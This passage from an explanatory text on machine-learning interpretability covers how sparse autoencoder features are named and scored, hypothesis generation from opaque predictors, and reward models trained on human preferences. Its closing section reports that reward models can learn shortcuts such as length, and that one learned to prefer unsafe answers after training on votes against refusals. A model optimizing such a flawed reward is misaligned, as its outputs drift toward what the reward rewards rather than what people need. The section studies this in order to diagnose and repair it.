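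Software often writes a feature's description from the excerpts that activate it most strongly, which may not resemble the other excerpts that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, and attributes the low recall to this mismatch. At those rates, the scorer would find 64 of 100 active excerpts and wrongly pick out about 11 others. Using artificial texts generated to strongly activate a feature can make the problem worse. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), the scorer found only 38% of the active excerpts with descriptions based on such texts, compared with 71% with descriptions based on ordinary text.

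Paulo and colleagues found that showing the describing model weaker cases too, though a sensible remedy, can produce descriptions too broad to be informative. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested one broad description, that a feature responds to web development instructions, by generating texts to fit it. The feature stayed at zero on those texts but activated strongly on texts about Dart, the programming language it actually responded to. A second feature supposedly responded to third-person singular verbs, but it was actually triggered by the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents a method for writing better descriptions, so its examples show the older ones at their worst.

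The usual tests also understate how often a broad description is wrong, because the feature is active in about half of their excerpts. Suppose a scorer identifies 90% of active excerpts and wrongly picks out 5% of inactive ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 92.5%. But according to Paulo and colleagues, an SAE feature is typically active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Among a million ordinary excerpts, at most 100 would be active, and the scorer would find at most 90 of those and wrongly pick out about 50,000 others. Someone who assumed that the feature was active wherever its description applied would nearly always be wrong.

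### Scores that say little about the name

A high score may not depend on the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. The active excerpts in these tests are 17 tokens long, and the pipeline cuts them so that the feature's peak is almost always on the ninth token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 random features, the rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

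Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. With random marks on the inactive excerpts, the rule would still score 0.880. There is little sign that the language models used this rule, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where the mark's position pointed to the wrong answer. They may therefore have used the descriptions to get their scores, but because the test can be passed without the description, a high score is weak evidence that the description is accurate.

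Chen's remedy is a negative control in which the descriptions are shuffled among the features. On excerpts cut at random places, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.331 with the right descriptions and at 0.013 with the shuffled ones. That difference is evidence that the descriptions contain real information, although 0.331 is much less impressive than the scores on the website.

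Scores for individual features are unstable as well. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When the only change was a new draw of example excerpts from the same text, agreement between repeated scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect. For three of the four scoring methods, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The average over all features hardly changed, so an average score can fairly summarize a large collection of names even when the score of any one name depends mostly on which excerpts were drawn.

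The average score can also mislead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the names for these models' features scored about as well as names for features of trained models. This is probably partly because even a random network passes along which words are in its input, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Such a description may correctly identify the text the feature responds to without revealing anything about what the model has learned.

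### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs find the features that a network uses. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they began with artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They counted a true feature as recovered if the SAE had a direction close to it.

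In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of values for each data point, recovered 43%. In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. The other three recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67% of the variance.

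With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different combinations come close to any point, as hospitals and cooking did for football. The SAEs also recovered mainly the most common features, because the loss is an average and rare features hardly affect it. This would be a serious weakness for someone using an SAE to look for a rare kind of behavior. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were active independently of one another, but TopK also did best on a separate artificial dataset with more realistic relations between features.

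For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues used the kind of control that Venet and colleagues had used on cancer genes. They trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near random values:

- In one, the decoder's directions were random and never changed.
- In another, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting point (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).
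- In a third, the encoder's weights were random and never changed, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which features become active.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. The table gives their headline figures for Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (accuracy of a scorer using the names) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
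| Sparse probing (accuracy of a probe with one SAE feature) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing tests whether editing SAE features can change one fact without disturbing others. Researchers copy the values of some features from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". Ideally, the model then continues as if Paris were in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

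Together, these scores slightly overstate how well the random SAEs did, because they don't all come from the same one. The SAE with fixed random directions scored 0.69 in probing but only 0.55 in causal editing, while the one with movable directions scored 0.66 in probing and 0.73 in editing. Across three models and layers, with repeated training runs, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

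The movable directions are also less random than described. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so training could have moved it quite far toward something meaningful. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. The encoder also matters, since only about 30% of the features had names that scored above 0.7 when its weights were random.

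So training accomplishes something, but SAEs with partly random directions do almost as well. A name that predicts a feature's activity with 90% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

### Whether the benchmarks can tell good SAEs from bad ones

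One defense of SAEs is that equal scores on a poor test don't show that two methods are equally good. Chanin (2026) found support for this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He scored one SAE five times with different random numbers and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be more than noise. For a probe with one SAE feature, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between 0.69 and 0.72.

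Two measures of SAE quality failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation deletes the SAE features most important to one probe and checks that other probes still work. Spurious Correlation Removal deletes features to remove a bias deliberately trained into a probe. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data, where the true features are known. It scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

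Probing did better, with a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the SAEs' true quality on properties that involved features the SAEs could capture. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. But on the easiest artificial tasks, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though the average match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so those scores couldn't separate fair SAEs from excellent ones. The interpretability measure couldn't be checked this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a name to describe.

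Chanin's results weaken the case for SAEs as much as the case against them, because the claim that SAEs find meaningful features rests largely on the same tests.

### SAE features against a simple probe

The 113 datasets come from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They reasoned that if SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should do well, especially when there is little data or the labels are unreliable. For each dataset, they picked the SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes, often 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this classifier with ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

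To keep luck out of the comparison, the researchers simulated a person who picks the method with the best validation score for each dataset. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved results on test data. With plenty of data, the simulated person picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce or classes were rare, and with wrong labels they did worse than plain logistic regression.

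SAE probes also generalized worse under distribution shift. One SAE feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature responded mainly to the English phrase, so its name was misleading outside the kind of text that had produced it. Another feature identified things connected with Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but the software had described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors.

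Readable features helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice problems in two datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one SAE feature had an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mostly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a period and the human ones with a space, so punctuation was a spurious clue to who wrote them. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another feature's predictions often differed from the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, this single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But the researchers found that examining an ordinary probe in the same way would also have revealed both problems.

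Later results mostly agree. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a new type of SAE that beats older ones clearly on SAEBench's original probing test but only marginally on the 113 datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares SAEs with probes on artificial activations, where the right answers are known. Probes reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.974 and the best SAE reached about 0.88, so the gap isn't just a result of noisy data.

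A fairer defense of SAEs is that they do a different job from probes. A probe needs labels, so it can find only what somebody has thought to look for. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a network trained on data from a particle detector. A probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for that task. But the SAE separated two kinds of detector activity that another label-free method merged into one direction. The hospital should train a probe for any property it already knows it wants to detect in its notes. It can use an SAE to suggest what else the notes contain, then test those candidates like any other machine-made features.

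### Changing the direction and watching the model

All the scores for names so far measure correlation, because the scorer only predicts when a feature is active. A causal test changes the feature and observes what the network does. Let d be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and let x·d be the weighted sum that gives the feature's strength in the activations x. Researchers can remove the direction or amplify it:

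removed: x′ = x − (x·d)d

amplified: x′ = x + s·d, for a chosen strength s

The network then continues its calculation from x′ instead of x. If removing a "football" direction makes the network worse at football and nothing else, the name describes something the network uses.

It is hard to remove one direction without affecting anything else when directions overlap. In the made-up network, removing the football direction from a cooking text changes its activations from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.36). The second activation, which represented cooking, loses almost two-thirds of its value. Someone who tested only recipes might conclude that the direction was about cooking. The test therefore needs controls, such as tasks that the removal shouldn't affect and random directions that alter the activations by the same amount.

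Causal tests can also find a meaning that descriptions of the input miss. Paulo and colleagues found that activating one feature made the model produce words related to reputation. The texts in which the feature was naturally active had no simple pattern, and its input description scored only 0.6 on detection. To score descriptions of such effects, they measured how much more probability a language model assigns to a description when given text generated with the intervention rather than without it. They compared interventions of equal strength because an extreme one can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe but shows very little.

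Even a successful edit doesn't prove that the network itself uses those features. Korznikov and colleagues could also make a model place Paris in Japan using partly random sparse autoencoders. Their procedure learns which of tens of thousands of features to copy, and a suitable combination may push the activations toward "Tokyo" whatever each feature means on its own.

The value of a causal test depends on how the feature will be used. The hospital can rank patients with a feature that doesn't affect the language model's output, as long as the feature predicts readmission. A developer who wants to change a model's behavior by changing a feature needs a causal test, because checking the feature's name against inputs doesn't show what the change will do. Even then, the test measures only effects on the model. Amplifying the hospital's feature might make the model write a more pessimistic note,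 but it wouldn't make any patient more likely to return.

### Testing the hospital's name

Suppose the direction in the hospital's language model is an SAE feature, and software has named it "patient lives alone". The doctors find this convincing, because people who live alone have nobody to notice when they get worse. The hospital takes 200 new notes, 100 in which the feature is active at various strengths and 100 in which it is inactive, and has a scorer use the name to pick out the active ones. The scorer picks 45 of the active notes and 5 of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. It gets about 50% when given the names of other features instead, so the name contains some information about when the feature is active.

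The scorer finds 24 of the 25 notes where the feature is strongest, but only 3 of the 25 where it is weakest. A doctor reads the notes where the feature is weaker and sees patients who live with a frail husband or whose daughter is abroad. She proposes the name "nobody at home who can help". With that name, the scorer now finds 80 of the active notes in the same set of 200 and wrongly picks out 8 others, a balanced accuracy of 86%.

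The doctor read those notes before choosing the new name, so they no longer count as held-out notes for testing it. On 200 fresh notes, the scorer finds 74 of the active ones and wrongly picks out 9, so it classifies 82.5% of the notes correctly. That is still much better than the result for the first name. The hospital now has a readable name that has been fairly tested on notes its own staff wrote in their usual style. It doesn't yet know whether the feature would respond to the same circumstances in another hospital's notes, or whether these patients come back because they lack help at home.

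## Turning an unexplained predictor into a hypothesis that can be tested

The hospital's name for its language-model feature, "nobody at home who can help", identifies most of the notes in which the feature is active. The feature predicts readmission, but a lack of help at home may not, because the part of the feature that the name misses could be what predicts it. To find out, the hospital has to test whether a lack of help at home predicts readmission without using the feature. If it does, the name is more useful than the feature in one respect, because people can work out what else should be true if it is right. For example, if patients come back because nobody helps them at home, having no family should matter less for those who go to a nursing home.

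The general procedure has five steps:

1. On fresh data, measure how much the opaque predictor adds to the variables people already know about.
2. Produce pairs of examples that differ in the predictor's score and in as little else as possible.
3. Ask people or a language model to describe the difference.
4. Have someone else measure the described quantity in new cases, and test whether it predicts the outcome.
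5. Where possible, change the quantity in an experiment and see whether the outcome changes.

### Predicting whom a judge will detain

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a neural network to predict these decisions from the defendant's mug shot alone. The network predicts only what judges do, so they don't claim that a face reveals whether someone is dangerous. They trained it on 22,696 arrests in one North Carolina county and reported results for another 9,604. They left a further 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the article, and the main findings held up on those too.

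The network had an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.780 for a model that also used the charge, criminal record, age and sex. Judges detained 23% of defendants overall, and the detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter of defendants with the highest scores than in the quarter with the lowest. The detention rates for people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

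Ludwig and Mullainathan then checked whether the network's predictions reflected only what researchers already knew. They collected each defendant's age, sex, race and skin tone, along with strangers' ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the face looked. Together these variables explained 1.6% of the variance in judges' decisions. The network's score alone explained 3.3%, and the score and variables combined explained 3.7%. They also paid people to guess which of two similar defendants a judge had detained, and the guesses were right only 51.4% of the time. So most of the signal in the network's score was new, but it remained unexplained.

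### Faces that differ in the score

A common way to explain an image classifier is to highlight the pixels that most affect its output. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that predicts age, and the method highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would show only where to look, without showing what has to change there to alter the prediction.

They instead generated pairs of faces. First they trained a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic mug shot G(z), with similar lists giving similar faces. They started from a random list and changed it in many small steps:

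z ← z + η∇m(G(z))

Here m is the predicted chance of detention, ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to z raises m fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Changing z keeps every image realistic. Changing the pixels directly would be simpler, but the result soon stops looking like a face. It could also raise the score through changes too small to see, like those that made a classifier label a school bus as an ostrich.

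Researchers who study such pairs themselves may see what they expect to see, so Ludwig and Mullainathan showed the pairs to paid participants. They first tested the procedure on age, which everybody can recognize. Without being told what differed, participants learned to pick the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair color.

The detention pairs were harder. In one example, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one face and 41% for the other. The 54 participants began close to chance but were right 67% of the time after 30 pairs with feedback. Nearly 40% of them then said that the faces differed in something like how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group of 343 people rated the real mug shots for grooming, and better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of detention.

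To find a second difference, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new predictor on pairs of detained and released defendants with matching grooming and skin tone, so that it couldn't use either trait to predict detention. They generated new faces with this predictor and showed them to 52 other participants. This time about 22% of the comments were about how heavy or full the face was. Defendants with fuller faces were less likely to be detained.

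The names were also new to practitioners. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on, they mentioned no aspect of appearance except race.

### How much of the signal a name keeps

A name can be correct and still miss most of what makes a feature predictive. The most useful measure of this is the share of the predictive signal that survives when the named quantity replaces the opaque feature:

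share kept = (AUC of the named quantity − 0.5) / (AUC of the opaque feature − 0.5)

Both AUCs must come from the same fresh cases. Suppose the hospital collects notes from 400 newer patients, 60 of whom were readmitted. A nurse who knows neither the feature's values nor the outcomes marks the notes of patients with nobody to help them. She marks 27 of the 60 who were readmitted (45%) and 85 of the 340 who weren't (25%). For a yes-or-no mark, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these rates, which is 0.60. If the feature has an AUC of 0.66 on the same patients, the name "nobody to help them" retains 0.10 of the feature's 0.16 advantage over chance, or about 63%. With only 60 readmissions, the true share could be from about a third to nearly all.

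Some of the loss comes from replacing a graded score with a yes or no. The hospital can check this by converting the feature to a yes or no too, with yes for the 112 notes where it is strongest. If that version has an AUC of 0.62, which is 0.12 above chance, the name keeps 0.10 of that 0.12, or 83%. The nurse could then recover some of the missing signal by grading how much help each patient has.

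The mug shot results allow the same calculation.

| Predictor of the judge's decision | Variance explained | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 3.31% | 0.625 |
| Well-groomed | 0.21% | 0.531 |
| Heavy-faced | 0.42% | 0.544 |
| Both names together | 0.61% | 0.553 |

The two names keep 42% of the signal when it is measured by AUC above 0.5 (0.053 of 0.125), but only 18% when it is measured by variance explained. These figures are roughly consistent, because for weak predictors the AUC's distance from 0.5 is roughly proportional to the correlation with the outcome, while the variance explained is the square of that correlation, and 0.42² is about 0.18. Anyone who reports such a share should therefore say which measure it uses.

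The share can also overstate how well a name explains the feature, because the named quantity may predict the outcome in ways that the feature doesn't. In the mug shot data, a heavy face still predicted release after Ludwig and Mullainathan took the network's score into account. So the hospital should also test whether the feature improves the prediction once the named quantity is known. Suppose the feature has an AUC of 0.61 among the 288 patients whose notes the nurse didn't mark. That is about two standard deviations above chance, which suggests the feature captures something the name doesn't.

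### Many hypotheses from a collection of texts

Generating faces produces one name per round. With text, an SAE can supply many candidates at once. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, describe a method called HypotheSAEs, which can look for what makes people click on headlines:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to represent a text.
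2. Select the SAE features that best predict clicks, for example with the lasso.
3. Show a language model headlines in which a selected feature is strong and others in which it is zero, and ask what distinguishes them. One answer was "mentions being surprised or shocked".

Each answer is a hypothesis about what attracts clicks. To test it, a language model reads held-out headlines and marks the ones that fit the description, and a regression then checks whether the marks predict clicks. The test doesn't use the SAE feature, so a wrong description can't pass just because the feature predicts well.

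Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with other methods. On artificial datasets with known hypotheses, its F1 score for recovering them was at least 0.06 higher. On real data, including headlines and speeches in Congress, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. It also used between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods that rely on language models throughout. Researchers have since applied it to data on which AI responses people prefer.

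The number of significant findings is a poor measure of how much signal the names keep, because in a large dataset even a name that captures only a small part of the feature can be significant. The pairs of real headlines are also less controlled than the generated faces, since two headlines differ in many ways. Most irrelevant differences cancel out over many examples, but some may not. The descriptions may also hold only for the strongest cases, as "patient lives alone" did.

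Even so, *Position* (2025), from the same research group, argues that SAEs are better suited than the alternatives to listing unknown concepts that predict an outcome.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for variables the researcher already knows about. The hospital could use this to skip features of its notes that merely reflect a patient's age. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE already trained on other texts and formally tests its features on the researcher's own data. Because the list of features is fixed before anyone looks at the outcome, the number of tests is known and the usual corrections for multiple testing apply.

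### A proposed sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining neural networks, said it had used them to find a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) for Alzheimer's. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is about Pleiades, a network that Prima Mente trained on human DNA. Goodfire describes Prima Mente as a customer, so both companies have an interest in the result.

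Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente had trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from Pleiades's activations for such fragments, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis. Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classification. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment length, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically studied it in Alzheimer's disease, where the literature pointed to methylation, a chemical marking of DNA.

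Goodfire then replaced the network with quantities a person can read. It computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates. It kept the 11 that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the training data, and fitted a logistic regression on them. It tested the model on 25 people from a separate study. For comparison, Goodfire built models the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

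| Inputs | AUC on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance on people from another study, which is the right kind of test. But the intervals overlap too much for these 25 people to show that it generalizes better than methylation. We also don't know how much of the full network's signal was kept. Calculating that would require the network's AUC on the same people, and Goodfire says only that the network performs comparably to leading protein tests.

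As a kind of negative control, Goodfire also applied its final classifier to Parkinson's disease data, where the AUC was 0.51. This may mean, as Goodfire concludes, that the classifier detects Alzheimer's disease specifically rather than brain disease in general, but a classifier that fails on any third dataset would give the same result. Another useful control would be to compare the 11 selected measures with 11 random ones from the same list. If the random ones did as well, fragment length might still matter, but the selected regions would not indicate which genes are involved. Goodfire reports that some of these regions lie near genes with a plausible link to Alzheimer's, but the cancer signatures that did no better than random genes had plausible links too.

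Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict the disease because the disease affects it or because of how the data were collected. Blood cells can break down in the tube and release their own DNA, so processing patients' samples later than healthy people's could create a difference in length. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and says validation in larger groups is under way, but there is no known independent confirmation yet. The result is a good reason to measure fragment lengths in a few hundred more people, but it doesn't yet justify using them for diagnosis.

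### What the name leaves out

All the named variables in the mug shot study, old and new, accounted for 27% of the variation in the network's score. Some of the other 73% has nothing to do with the outcome, so the knowledge still to be discovered has to be measured using the judges' decisions instead of the score. The named variables explained 2.18% of the variance in those decisions, and adding the network's score raised this to 3.87%. The named variables therefore missed about 44% of the variance that could be predicted from all of this information.

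Some of that gap probably comes from poor measurement of the named features. Two people's ratings of how well-groomed the same face was had a correlation of only 0.14. Ludwig and Mullainathan averaged about 11 ratings per face, which by a standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.64. With perfect ratings, grooming would explain roughly 0.33% of the variance instead of 0.21%.

To study the remainder, the hospital can predict the feature's value from the nurse's mark and subtract that prediction from the actual value. If the remainder doesn't predict readmission in new patients, it is noise, and the name can replace the feature. If it predicts readmission only on wards where doctors use a certain template for their notes, it is probably a shortcut, and the hospital is better off without it. If it predicts readmission on every ward and in other hospitals, it is worth trying again to name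 it, using pairs of notes that match on help at home.

Further rounds may not find everything. People can name a difference only if they have a concept for it, and Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure could not have produced an idea as new as gravity or probability once was. The generated examples are also limited to what the generator can produce. If part of a network's accuracy comes from patterns too faint to see, as in the experiments with mislabeled photographs, a generator of realistic faces may never show them.

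Whether the remainder matters depends on the use. The hospital can keep the feature for ranking next month's patients, since its AUC of 0.66 is higher than the name's 0.60. A hospital whose doctors write different notes might prefer the name, because a nurse can ask any patient, "Who will be at home?"

### Why a tested name is not yet a cause

The generated faces show what changes the network's score, which may not be what influences the judge. A defendant who looks well-groomed may also speak more calmly in court, and the judge may be responding to the calm speech.

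Such alternatives are much easier to check once a feature has a name. Ludwig and Mullainathan had people rate the mug shots for signs of mental health problems and poverty, and used drug charges as a sign of substance abuse. Both named features still predicted detention after accounting for these factors. In an experiment, they also randomly altered the grooming or fullness of artificial faces, attached random charges and criminal records, and asked participants whom they would detain. Participants more often chose the less well-groomed and the thinner faces. Because the alterations were random, they must have caused the difference in choices.

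But the participants were not judges, and their decisions sent no one to jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the question. They suggest, for example, varying the size of the screen on which a court sees defendants who appear by video, since appearance should matter less when it is harder to see.

The hospital's name for the feature has the same weakness. Patients with nobody at home may also be poorer or have waited longer to seek treatment, and either could be why they return. To test the cause, the hospital could randomly choose which of these patients get visits from a nurse. In the 400 notes, 27 of the 112 marked patients returned, or 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 16%, the hospital would need about 390 marked patients in each group, so it would have to wait for roughly 2,800 patients to go home.

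The test should also include some patients who have help. If the visits prevented just as many readmissions among them as among patients without help, the visits would be worth paying for, but the hospital would have little reason to think it had found out why its feature works.

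## Features used to reward a model in training

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to write take-home letters that tell patients what to do and when to call. No formula defines a good letter, but nurses can read two drafts and choose the better one. Companies that build chatbots have the same problem, so they usually train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

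A reward model's score is itself a feature. The reward model is usually a language model whose last step computes the score as a single number, w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b, from its final activations, and nobody can say exactly what the score measures. The hospital's features have so far only had to predict an outcome, but a reward also has to stay accurate while training pushes its value as high as possible.

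### How a reward model learns from choices

The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, gives every response a score r and assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one draft scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model predicts that a nurse will choose the first with probability 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the nurse chooses the first draft and 1.31 if she chooses the second. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

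The loss depends on what people chose, not on why they chose it. Suppose the nurses care only about clarity, but clearer drafts tend to be longer, so the longer draft wins 60% of the time. A reward model that could detect only length would minimize its loss by giving the longer draft an extra ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. A real reward model can detect much more than length, but it has no direct measure of clarity. It has to rely on properties of the text that correlate with clarity, and length is easy to detect. Held-out comparisons won't reveal the mistake, because longer drafts win 60% of those too.

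### What people's choices contain

Developers can look for such properties before they train anything. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven public collections of preferences with a method similar to HypotheSAEs:

1. They computed an embedding of each response, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and trained an SAE on the differences. Each collection got its own SAE with only 32 features, about 4 of which are active for any pair.
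2. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described how the two responses differed. To check the description's fidelity, a second model read 300 other pairs and marked which response fitted the description better. They kept a description only if these marks correlated significantly with the feature's values after a Bonferroni correction.
3. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted people's choices from the feature and the difference in length between the responses. This shows how the feature relates to people's choices when length stays the same.

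The fidelity check is not very strict. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, so a description can miss most of what the feature responds to and still pass. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading examples with a range of feature values.

The SAE features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an opaque reward model. That is about two-thirds of the opaque model's advantage over guessing. The predictions used the features' values rather than their descriptions, so the properties named in the descriptions may predict those choices less well.

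In one collection, some annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features. To measure how often matches occur by chance, the researchers substituted four random inactive features, and 33.3% of explanations matched. The difference suggests that the feature descriptions capture some of the reasons people give.

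The table shows how much more or less often a response wins when it has a given property, in percentage points, holding length constant. Chat Arena is a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The other collections come from annotators or Reddit votes.

| Collection | Property of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chat Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
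| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Human preference datasets partly contradict one another. Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred refusals of unethical requests, while Chat Arena's visitors voted heavily against refusals. In the Chat Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strong, one chatbot had typically been right to refuse a toxic request and the other had written something unsafe. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, so they may unknowingly train it on conflicting preferences.

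The result for sustainability looks like a shortcut. Three-quarters of the annotators in that collection described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the remarks about sustainability were mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model could easily learn to penalize the topic itself, even where it is relevant, such as in an answer about how to insulate a house.

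Movva and colleagues then tried to repair the Chat Arena data. They took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the result. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original data, and did no measurably worse on the other questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The repaired model is still poor, since every reward model listed in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) scores above 80% on the same questions. The test also doesn't measure how a chatbot trained with the reward model would behave.

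Movva and colleagues point out that these features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. They add that a model can learn a feature either way. A feature that isn't a cause is useless for choosing an intervention, but it can do harm as part of a reward, because training will still make it more common in the model's outputs.

A description also matters more when a feature is used as a reward than it did for predicting readmissions. The refusal feature is one of the best in the collection by every test of prediction, because the people who cast the held-out votes disliked refusals too. Only someone who knows what it measures can tell that a chatbot shouldn't learn from it.

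### Rewards built from readable parts

Instead of examining the data beforehand, developers can try to make the reward model itself readable. Zhang and colleagues' model, SARM, computes its score as a weighted sum of SAE features:

r = w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

In one approach, researchers first train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the middle layer of a language model. They use only the last token of each sentence because they want features that describe a passage rather than a single word. They then discard the layers above the middle, freeze the SAE's encoder, and train the remaining layers and the feature weights on people's choices. In the larger version, at most 192 of 65,536 features can be active for a response, so a developer can list every term that went into its score.

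GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one it described as calculations and programming has a positive weight. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and the other scores hardly changed.

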